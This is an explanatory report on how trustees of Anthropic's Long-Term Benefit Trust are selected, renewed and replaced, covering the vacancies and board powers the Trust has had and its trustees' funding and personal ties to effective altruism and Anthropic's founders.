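# How trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are chosen, why they leave, and whether they are independent

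## What the Trust is and what its trustees control

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. The Trust has five seats for trustees, who come from outside the company. Since 2023 they have included the heads of several charities and think tanks, an AI safety researcher, a former judge, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a physicist. The sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

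Trustees hold no Anthropic stock, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service, according to the company's July 2026 announcement of a new trustee. Anthropic also describes them as independent of its management and investors. But trustees' employers, professional circles and convictions can also sway their judgment. How much those ties matter depends on what the trustees can do, and their main power is to choose directors.

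### The public benefit corporation

In an ordinary American corporation, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. The directors choose and oversee the chief executive. Many companies also pay their directors partly in stock. Anthropic argued in its September 2023 announcement of the Trust that all of these mechanisms push directors to put the stockholders' financial interests first.

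Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit written into the company's charter. The charter commits Anthropic to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Under this form, a board that held back a profitable model because it seemed dangerous could defend the decision as part of its duty to balance stockholders' interests with the public's. But the form gives the public no power over the directors. If a board neglected the public's interest, only the stockholders could replace it, and they might have profited from the neglect. Anthropic cited this gap as its reason for adding the Trust.

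### Why the founders wanted a trust, and how it began

The company's argument starts from externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public cannot. Anthropic expected AI to have externalities of unprecedented size, including national security risks, economic disruption and large gains in human health. It also thought that laws and social norms had not caught up with the technology.

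Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, give much the same account in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They add that the founders saw safety and commercial success as linked, because a company that falls behind commercially cannot lead on safety. The founders therefore wanted a structure that could commit the company to its mission and still attract investors. Both accounts come from the company's side, so they are good evidence of what the founders said they wanted but weaker evidence of how the arrangement would work under pressure.

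Anthropic expected the trustees to involve themselves in extreme events, not in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. One of its examples was a choice between testing a new model carefully for catastrophic risks and releasing it before anyone else. On this theory, directors who owed their seats to the Trust would have a reason to insist on the testing.

Anthropic began planning the Trust in 2021, its first year. It wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A, an early round of outside investment. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic reworked the legal structure and looked for candidates. The company designed the structure and searched it for weaknesses with help from John Morley of Yale Law School; David Berger, Amy Simmerman and other lawyers at the firm Wilson Sonsini; and Noah Feldman and Seth Berman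 of Harvard Law School and the consultancy Ethical Compass Advisors.

When its Series C investment round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to give the Trust its powers. That September, it announced the Trust publicly and named five trustees, whom Anthropic's board had picked after a year-long search. The company called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the structure to others.

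### Class T stock and the board seats

The Trust's power over the board comes from Class T stock, a special class of Anthropic stock that only the Trust holds. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed so that regulators could review its share sale, this stock generally lets the Trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board's authorized seats. The stock carries no vote on other stockholder matters and no economic rights. In September 2026 Anthropic combined the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. This did not change the Trust's voting rights, because it still holds the whole class.

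Under the original plan, which Morley and his co-authors describe, the Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company reached certain fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. It chose to go slowly because it wanted a chance to correct mistakes in an untried structure, and because it believed that a young company works best when few parties have a say in running it.

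The board has since grown to seven seats. The Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026). One of those four choices also needs approval from the company's side.

In a statement that Anthropic (2026) published in January, Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, named Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, as two of the directors the Trust had chosen. Anthropic announced that the Trust also appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Trust appears to have chosen a fourth director too, the former Microsoft and General Motors finance chief Chris Liddell. Anthropic's announcement did not say who appointed him, but loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, concluded by elimination in *Anthropic's corporate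 structure* that the Trust had. Before the stock market listing, holders of common stock elected two other directors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president. Investors with preferred stock elected the seventh, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital.

The Trust has the right to fill four board seats, but leaving one empty weakens its influence. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops noted that the Trust had still not chosen a replacement in early October. That left the Trust with three of the six directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could generally break a tied vote. The trustees could have ended this situation by appointing someone.

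Even with all four seats filled, the trustees' control is indirect. Anthropic's board makes the company's most important decisions, and the trustees do not sit on it. Trustees who thought a new model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they had elected. The Class T stock entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company, and loops gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. The Trust cannot veto these actions, but the notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors.

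### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows, in which the trustees manage the trust to achieve a stated aim. Most trusts instead benefit particular people, such as the children of the person who set them up. The Trust's aim matches Anthropic's own. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its public benefit purpose and with the interests of the people its conduct affects. No member of the public is a beneficiary in the ordinary legal sense.

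The Trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow role is to keep the Trust under Delaware's law and courts. It has no part in choosing directors. In this report, "trustees" means only the people in the five voting seats.

### Advice and information

Besides electing directors, the trustees advise the board and Anthropic's leadership on major decisions, especially those involving the risks of AI and its effects on society. They can also advise on specific subjects. For example, when the economist Ben Bernanke joined, Anthropic said he would contribute to its economic research. Trustees also receive safety reports under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. They can ask for other information they reasonably need, but Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic may withhold some of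 it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data.

Advising and overseeing can conflict, because a trustee who helps management reach a decision may later have to judge the directors who approved it. But a trustee who never spoke with management would know much less about the company.

### Who has served

Nine people have been trustees. The table gives the post that each held on appointment, and its dates generally follow public announcements.

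| Trustee | Post at appointment | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation (policy research institute) | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive and president, Evidence Action (global health charity) | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative (global health charity) | 2023 | Still serving |
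| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center (AI safety research group) | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US (charity that housed effective altruist projects) | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security (national security think tank) | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (foreign policy think tank) | January 2026 | August 2026 |
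| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution (policy think tank) | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy, Harvard University | October 2026 | Still serving |

Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Stubbs filled one of two open seats, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The other had been open since Cuéllar left in August and was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. The company had not announced anyone for it by early December.

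The table's dates show that the Trust has not had five trustees at once since Matheny left in December 2023. Between April 2024 and June 2025, Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees, and they put Kreps and Hastings on the board. With so few trustees, each one's outside ties matter more than they would in a full group of five.

### After the stock market listing

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each on November 18, and trading on Nasdaq began the next day. The Trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors, but the listing changed who controls the other votes. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders now holds a single new share, Class F. It carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other three directors, but no claim on profits. The co-founders had never had extra votes before, and the aim was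 to help insulate them from outside shareholders' pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Ordinary shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, so they cannot outvote the founders' share. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use it, Lichtenberg explains, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. Because the Trust elects a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating and governance committee, according to Reuters in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, which also receives advance notice when the trustees plan to appoint a new trustee.

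## How trustees are chosen and how long they serve

A new trustee needs the votes of a majority of the serving trustees. Stockholders, employees and managers have no vote. Before deciding, the trustees must consider the views of Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the other trustees judge whether a colleague should continue.

For most of the Trust's existence, outsiders knew little more than that. In early October 2026, loops pointed out that the Trust agreement, the contract that sets the trustees' powers and terms, might contain further rules on selection that outsiders could not check. The Wall Street Journal made a similar complaint on October 22, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

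Four days later Anthropic filed for its stock market listing and attached 33 exhibits. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), these included the agreements governing the Trust and the founders' voting company. In the final prospectus, which Zinner summarized in November, Anthropic specified that trustees appoint by majority vote and may serve any number of terms.

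### From an open seat to an announcement

A seat opens when a trustee resigns, is removed or finishes a term without renewal. The trustees evidently face no short deadline for filling it, since they took 18 months to bring in anyone new after Jason Matheny left in December 2023.

Outsiders know less about how the trustees find candidates than about any other step. Anthropic has described only the search for the first five trustees, which its board ran. It has not said who proposed the four people appointed since, or how many others the trustees considered. The trustees may ask the company for resources that the Trust's work reasonably requires, so they could have Anthropic's staff help with a search. That would save a lot of work for trustees with full-time jobs elsewhere, but it would also let the company shape the list of candidates before the formal consultation began.

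After the consultation, the trustees vote. Anthropic does not publish the date of the vote or the count, so the public learns of a new trustee only when the company announces one. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, joined in October 2026. Kahn reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised his record of following evidence against prevailing opinion, and that Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, cited his experience leading large scientific projects. These statements show that the company's leadership welcomed the choice, but not whether it suggested Stubbs or merely had no objection.

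### What "in consultation with Anthropic" could mean

Anthropic used this phrase when it announced Richard Fontaine's appointment in June 2025 and again a year later, when Ben Bernanke joined. The phrase could describe very different amounts of influence. The trustees might simply tell the company whom they have picked and go ahead. They might discuss several candidates with the chief executive and drop some because of what they hear. Or they might never elect anyone the company opposes, which would amount to a veto even if no rule grants one.

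Trustees "must consult with and consider the views of" the directors and chief executive before electing a candidate, according to Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the arrangement. This legal duty requires more than notice but stops short of a veto, so trustees may still elect a candidate after considering an objection.

Advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee gives the company a further safeguard, but its usefulness depends on how early it comes. With a day's notice, the company could do little more than protest, while a month would give it time to lobby individual trustees.

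Anthropic and its lawyers probably did not intend a formal veto over the appointment of trustees, because they explicitly wrote one for a different decision. One of the four directors the Trust elects holds a specially designated seat. If the Trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. These details come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Neither Zinner nor Morley and colleagues describe such a step for trustees.

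An informal veto is harder to rule out. The trustees depend on Anthropic for information, and someone who joined over the chief executive's objection would start on bad terms with the people a trustee is supposed to advise. Sitting trustees might choose another candidate to avoid a fight over one seat. But the company has no vote on their renewal, so it cannot easily punish them for ignoring its wishes. No dispute over a candidate has become public, which could be because the company never objected to anyone or because the trustees quietly dropped everyone it disliked.

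The consultation is also partly circular, because the trustees must consult directors whom the Trust elected. Reed Hastings, for example, can comment on candidates who would later help decide whether he stays on the board. Daniela Amodei receives the advance notice as a committee member, but the Trust does not control her board seat.

### How Anthropic found the first five

Trustees elect their successors, but Anthropic's board chose the first ones because there were no trustees yet to elect them. Anthropic said it was looking for thoughtful people of strong character who deeply understood AI's risks, benefits and likely course. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a trustee has these qualities, although an interviewer can form a view.

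*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders took part in choosing the trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that picking five people to oversee such consequential decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Frazier thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

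Founders who sincerely want a check on their own power will still tend to pick trustees who share their idea of what would count as abusing it. Such trustees might act firmly if the founders abandoned the mission, but they might be slow to see a flaw in the mission itself or in how the founders pursue it.

The founders had no obvious neutral party to choose the first trustees. A court or government agency could have done it, but neither normally does this for a private company, and a government might have used the power for its own ends. Charitable foundations usually start the same way, with a donor picking the first board. The first choice matters more when the board then picks all its own successors, because an early bias can pass from one group to the next.

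### Who elected the later trustees

Anthropic has announced four trustees since the first five. The table shows who was serving when each joined. It is based on the announcements, so it could be wrong if the trustees voted well before Anthropic announced their choice.

| New trustee | Announced | Trustees then serving | How many of them Anthropic's board had chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson | 3 of 3 |
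| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 | Shah, Fontaine and possibly Bahl and Robinson | 1 of 2, or 3 of 4 |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar | 1 of 3 |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke | 1 of 3 |

Anthropic's board had chosen all three people who could vote on Fontaine's election, and any two of them could have elected him.

Of the trustee elections, Cuéllar's is the one where it is least clear who voted. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left in the month that Cuéllar joined, and Anthropic included a farewell statement from Robinson in its announcement of the appointment. If Bahl and Robinson voted before leaving, there were four voters, and the three whom Anthropic's board had picked could have elected Cuéllar without Fontaine's support. If they had already left, only Shah and Fontaine remained, and both had to agree. Anthropic has not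 said whether Bahl and Robinson voted.

By the time Bernanke joined, Shah, the chair, was the only trustee left from the founding group, and Fontaine and Cuéllar could have outvoted him. In October, Fontaine and Bernanke could likewise have elected Stubbs without Shah's vote.

But the search that led to Stubbs may have started under a different group of trustees. The Chinese financial journalist 杨 reported in July, in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, that Anthropic planned to add one more trustee after Bernanke. Cuéllar was still on the Trust then, and left in August for a job at Anthropic. Stubbs may be the additional trustee Anthropic had planned, or may have filled Cuéllar's seat. Anthropic has not said whether Cuéllar had any part in the search.

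Shah is the only trustee who was serving at all four appointments. When Shah leaves, no trustee picked by Anthropic's board will remain, but the board's original choice will still have had an effect. The board chose the three people who chose Fontaine, and Fontaine was serving when each of the next three trustees joined. The board's influence weakens with every round because each new trustee brings other acquaintances and opinions. It weakens faster the further the trustees look beyond people they already know.

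### One-year terms and renewal by peers

Most trustees have served more than one term or left before their first one ended. If the founding trustees' terms began no later than the September 2023 announcement, Shah has needed at least three renewals, and Bahl and Robinson needed two each. Fontaine needed one to stay past the one-year mark in June 2026, which brings the total to at least eight. Anthropic does not appear to have announced any of these renewals, and outsiders do not know whether any trustee faced opposition.

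Morley and colleagues explained that the short term is meant to ensure that trustees' peers reevaluate them often. It gives the Trust a simple way to part with someone who has stopped attending meetings or has taken on a conflicting job. The other trustees can decline to renew that person's term without proving misconduct, as they might have to if they removed a trustee mid-term.

But that also makes a dissenting trustee easier to drop. In a group of three, a trustee whose term is ending needs only one ally to stay if they may vote on their own reelection. If they may not, both of the others have to agree, so either one could end a colleague's service. Many institutions that want independent judgment make their members hard to remove. US federal judges, for instance, serve for life so that nobody can threaten their jobs over a ruling, whereas an Anthropic trustee's position is secure for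 at most a year.

Trustees have no term limit, however, so one who gets along with the rest can stay indefinitely and gain influence as others come and go. Long-serving trustees can also remember past decisions, which matters because the Trust has had so much turnover. Shah has chaired the Trust since the beginning, and by October 2026 the next most experienced trustee, Fontaine, had served for only 16 months. New trustees would have had few people besides Shah to ask how earlier directors were picked or what Anthropic had promised the Trust.

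Short terms also make departures hard to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether a trustee turned down another year or the other trustees did not offer one.

### How many seats have been empty

The table below counts the Trust's empty seats since September 2023. Each period begins and ends in the month of a change. A "vacant seat-month" is one seat empty for one month.

| Period | Trustees serving | Empty seats | Months | Vacant seat-months |
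|---|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 28 |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| January to July 2026 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| July to August 2026 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| August to October 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| October to December 2026 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 39 | 58 |

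Over 39 months, the Trust's five seats have been empty an average of about 30% of the time. The Trust had only three trustees for 22 of those months.

Five trustees have left, so the Trust has had an empty seat for an average of nearly 12 months per departure. That is close to the year Anthropic's board spent on its original search. The trustees may be slow because they are careful, but if a search takes a year and starts only after someone leaves, a five-person body will seldom be full. Starting earlier would help, and so would asking departing trustees to stay until a successor is ready, as many boards do. The pace picked up in 2026, when three new trustees joined within ten months.

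The number of votes needed for a majority depends on how many trustees are serving. With four or five trustees, it is three. With three trustees, it is two. This assumes the rule means a majority of the trustees then in office, as Zinner describes it. If it meant a majority of all five seats, three trustees would have to agree unanimously.

Between February and July 2026, the Trust had three trustees and the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. If trustees choose directors by the same majority rule, two of them could have decided who held most of the board seats, though one of those seats needed extra approval. Investors valued the company at $965 billion during those months, according to Kahn.

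Two like-minded trustees out of three could also take over the Trust. They could elect an ally to the fourth seat over the third trustee's objection. The three allies could then fill the fifth seat and decline to renew the dissenter's term when it ran out. Within about a year, they and their allies would hold every occupied seat. If all five seats were filled at the start, the same plan would need three trustees and would have to wait for a seat to open. There is no sign that any trustees have tried this, but the possibility is a good reason to fill seats promptly, because a wider mix of people would make a takeover harder.

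### The case for letting trustees choose their successors

The case for having sitting trustees choose new ones rests largely on problems with the other groups that could do it. If Anthropic's stockholders elected the trustees, the Trust would answer to the people whose financial interests it exists to balance. If management chose them, executives would be picking their own overseers. Employees know the company well, but many hold its stock and all depend on its success. Elected officials would bring political interests, and the company might be in a dispute with the government that had appointed its trustees.

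Sitting trustees have fewer of these conflicts because they hold no stock, and they know from experience what the job demands. They can also pick someone no electorate would think of, or someone investors would vote down as too cautious. Morley and colleagues compare the method to how directors of a hospital or another nonprofit with commercial income choose new directors. Many private universities and charitable foundations do the same.

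Some evidence suggests that companies can do well under self-perpetuating boards. Foundations control several large Danish companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, and many foundation boards choose their own members. The economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues have found that Danish companies under foundation control keep their managers longer, borrow less and survive longer than other companies. This suggests that a company does not need profit-seeking owners to stay healthy. It is weaker evidence on whether a self-perpetuating board would stop a company from doing something profitable but dangerous, as Anthropic's trustees might have to, because few of the Danish companies have faced such a choice.

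### The case against it

People tend to recruit people like themselves, so trustees who find candidates through their own acquaintances and interview them for good judgment will probably favor those who reason as they do. Over several rounds of appointments, this could produce a group that agrees too easily and does not notice what it has overlooked.

The trustees' choices so far only partly match that worry. The four people they have elected come from national security, law, economics and physics, fields that the founding group mostly did not cover. But all four had already held senior posts at well-known institutions, and the trustees have not added another AI safety researcher since Paul Christiano left in April 2024.

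That absence stands out because AI safety was the first kind of expertise Anthropic listed for the Trust in its October 2026 filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." A defender could answer that the trustees' main task is to pick directors, and that people who have run large institutions should be good at it. Those directors can hire technical experts. But if Anthropic's researchers disagreed about whether a model was safe, the trustees would find it harder to judge which side to believe.

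Self-election also means that nobody outside the Trust can vote the trustees out. The Trust left two of its five seats open from April 2024 to June 2025. Stockholders in an ordinary company could raise such a delay at the annual meeting and vote against the directors, but nobody could do that to the trustees. Stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but this takes a very large majority, so it is a practical remedy in a crisis but not for slow recruiting.

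Supporters say that self-election insulates the trustees from management, but the consultation rule limits that benefit because it lets Anthropic's executives comment on a candidate before the vote. No other outside party with an interest in the choice has a right to be consulted, and the public learns the candidate's name only after the vote.

OpenAI's experience points to another weakness of this method. In November 2023 the directors of its nonprofit, who also chose their own members, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him soon left, as Stokel-Walker recounts. Because the directors chose their own members, they were free to act against Altman, but they had no supporters to back them up afterward. An elected board might also have lost, but it could have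 claimed to speak for its voters. Anthropic's trustees could face similar trouble if they used the directors they appoint to remove a popular chief executive.

Some institutions mix the two methods. At Yale University, ten trustees choose their own successors, while graduates elect six others. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the Danish brewer, goes further by having a national academy of sciences elect its board. Anthropic could let an outside scientific body fill one or two of the Trust's five seats. At least one trustee would then be someone whom neither the company nor the current trustees had picked, and a deadline could keep the seat from staying empty. But the outside body would have its own interests, and someone would have to decide which body to use.

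## The founding trustees' ties to effective altruism

Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and careful reasoning to look for the ways of giving and working that help others most. The movement first focused on global poverty, and many members later came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers to humanity. All five trustees Anthropic's board picked in 2023 had some link to the movement. Zach Robinson became the head of its central organization while a trustee. The others had weaker links, such as a past job, a grant to their employer or a friendship.

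Most of these links run through two organizations, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, co-founded both. GiveWell researches charities and recommends the ones that do the most good per dollar. Open Philanthropy made grants, mainly with the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the couple's foundation and became independent in 2017 (Coacci 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder).

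### The five trustees

Robinson worked at Open Philanthropy before he became interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US. Effective Ventures' projects included the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum. Robinson became the Centre's chief executive in February 2024, and for almost two years he led it while serving on the Trust.

When the boards of Effective Ventures announced in late 2023 that Robinson would lead the Centre, they disclosed that he had recused himself from the selection. He was then running the US charity whose board formally made the choice. The disclosure did not concern Anthropic, but his seat on the Trust was already public, and a member of the movement raised it in the discussion of the announcement. This person worried that others in the movement would find it harder to criticize Anthropic if the head of the Centre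 was affiliated with it, but guessed that a leader of Robinson's ability was worth that drawback. Holding both roles could also have affected Robinson's work as a trustee, because many of the people the Centre serves work at Anthropic, hope to work there or strongly oppose it.

Kanika Bahl was tied to effective altruism mainly through her charity's funding. She runs Evidence Action, which treats children for parasitic worms and supplies chlorine to make drinking water safe. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the charity as a long-term GiveWell grantee. Evidence Action does not exist to promote effective altruism, and a grant for clean water is weak evidence of Bahl's views on AI.

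Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, co-founded IDinsight, which measures whether antipoverty programs work, and became GiveWell's managing director in 2020. He left in 2022 to lead the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which is not part of the effective altruism movement. It helps governments in poorer countries obtain medicines and improve their health systems. Shah has also spoken at several of the movement's conferences, according to the same forum post.

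Paul Christiano had the closest known personal tie to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He and Amodei once shared a house with Karnofsky while both were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and they later worked together at OpenAI. Christiano then founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. Many people in the effective altruism movement consider this work among the most important anyone can do, but the center does not lead the movement.

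Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, which is decades older than effective altruism and gets most of its money from the US government. His tie to the movement came largely through grants. Before RAND, he set up a center on security and technology at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He and Christiano had left by April 2024 because of other work, so the remaining three trustees had much more time to influence the Trust.

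### Grants to the trustees' employers

The table shows the main known support that each trustee's employer received from these funders.

| Trustee | Employer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson | Centre for Effective Altruism (from 2024) | Most of its funding, from Open Philanthropy |
| Bahl | Evidence Action | About $200 million from Moskovitz and Tuna by 2025, according to Coacci; in January 2022 GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million for its safe water program |
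| Shah | Clinton Health Access Initiative | GiveWell grants for particular health programs |
| Christiano | Alignment Research Center | $265,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2022 |
| Matheny | RAND Corporation | More than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, for work on AI and biosecurity |

The two figures for Evidence Action may overlap, because Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation has paid for many grants that GiveWell recommended.

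The three organizations depended on Open Philanthropy to different degrees. RAND takes in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so losing Open Philanthropy's support would have hurt particular projects but not the institute as a whole. The Centre for Effective Altruism would have struggled to survive without its main funder. Evidence Action was somewhere between them, and the $200 million it received was among the largest sums that Moskovitz and Tuna had given to any group.

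None of this money went to the trustees for their service, and most of it paid for work unrelated to Anthropic. A funder that supports chlorine dispensers because they save children's lives would have little reason to stop because Bahl had displeased an AI company. But a chief executive who depends on a donor usually tries to stay on good terms with them, even if nobody mentions a condition. When the donor has also invested in the company that the chief executive helps oversee, that creates a possible conflict of interest.

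### Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic

Moskovitz was such a donor, and he took part in Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, led the round. Other investors included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit.

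Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of the movement's biggest donors, led Anthropic's next round. Moskovitz was not among the investors that Anthropic named when it announced the round. FTX put in $500 million and later collapsed because of Bankman-Fried's fraud. Its bankruptcy managers sold Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024 to help repay customers, Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, three of the movement's largest donors, had therefore all backed Anthropic before it announced the Trust.

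Moskovitz was also a nonvoting observer at Anthropic's board meetings for a time. In early 2025, he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit. Their spokesman told The New York Times that they did this so they would not profit personally from selling the shares, but declined to name the nonprofit, according to the excerpt that Jacobine (2026) posted as *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The newspaper put the stake's value at billions of dollars on the day of the November 2026 listing. A year earlier, Coacci had put it at $500 million and reported that the nonprofit would reinvest the returns.

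After the transfer, the couple no longer stands to gain personally, but the nonprofit will have more to spend if Anthropic's shares rise. Outsiders do not know whether the nonprofit will fund any organization connected to a trustee.

Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its investors. Moskovitz and Tuna still held the shares themselves from the Trust's announcement in September 2023 until early 2025. For much of that time, Robinson, Bahl and Shah were the only trustees, and two of the three led organizations that had received much of their money from an Anthropic investor. They owned no shares and so met the company's definition of independence, but its announcements did not reveal this connection. The 2023 announcement gave each trustee's job title and did not mention grants.

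More money may soon come from Anthropic's founders. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that all seven have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. If many of the company's newly rich employees give through GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, much of their money may go to causes unrelated to AI, according to Transformer. Global health charities like Shah's and Bahl's are obvious candidates for this money, so a trustee who owns no shares could still lead an organization that benefits when the share price rises.

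Some groups have set rules against this kind of conflict. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a similar rule for organizations that employ its trustees.

### Karnofsky and Anthropic's founders

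The founders' own connection with the movement predates Anthropic. Pollard writes that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, discussed which charities could do the most good during a car ride when they were doctoral students. Amodei was an early follower of GiveWell and wrote a guest post for its blog. He was also the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate at least 10% of one's income. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, published an essay in 2019 on why he identified as an effective altruist. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many of the company's early employees also came from the movement.

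Karnofsky connects this group to the trustees more directly than anyone else. He was Dario Amodei's roommate and later married Daniela. Each of the first five trustees had a link to one of the two organizations he co-founded. Robinson and Shah had worked at them, Christiano had advised one, and Bahl's and Matheny's employers had received grants from them. Some of these links are weak. For example, Karnofsky had moved to Open Philanthropy before Shah joined GiveWell. Nothing public suggests that Karnofsky proposed any of the five to Anthropic's board.

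By 2024 Karnofsky had left the leadership of Open Philanthropy and become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he wrote about voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. Cuéllar, who later became a trustee, was then the endowment's president. The endowment disclosed Karnofsky's marriage in his online biography.

Karnofsky also addressed his conflict of interest in his 2024 post *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. His wife owned significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI. He wrote that he would pause AI development if the decision were his, and that nearly everything he advocated would probably lower the value of that equity, if it had any effect. He added that he did not expect this to reassure everyone.

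Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it. Mathews and Goldman first reported the hire in February, and the company confirmed that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy and reporting to Kaplan. His profile on the website of a Harvard research center lists the design of that policy as his main focus. Transformer reports that he led the work on the version the company released in February 2026.

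His job matters for the Trust because trustees receive safety reports under this policy and are supposed to help judge whether it is adequate. During 2025, Robinson was overseeing a policy that a co-founder of his former employer was helping to write. Bahl was in a similar position because her charity had received large grants through the organizations Karnofsky had built. Neither trustee answered to him, but people often find it awkward to tell a former colleague or benefactor that his work is not good enough, particularly when he is married to the company's president.

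### How Anthropic describes the connection

Anthropic's leaders have played down the company's link to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and called it "a bit of an outdated term." Amanda Askell, an early employee who had signed the giving pledge, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at the company but that the movement was not a theme there.

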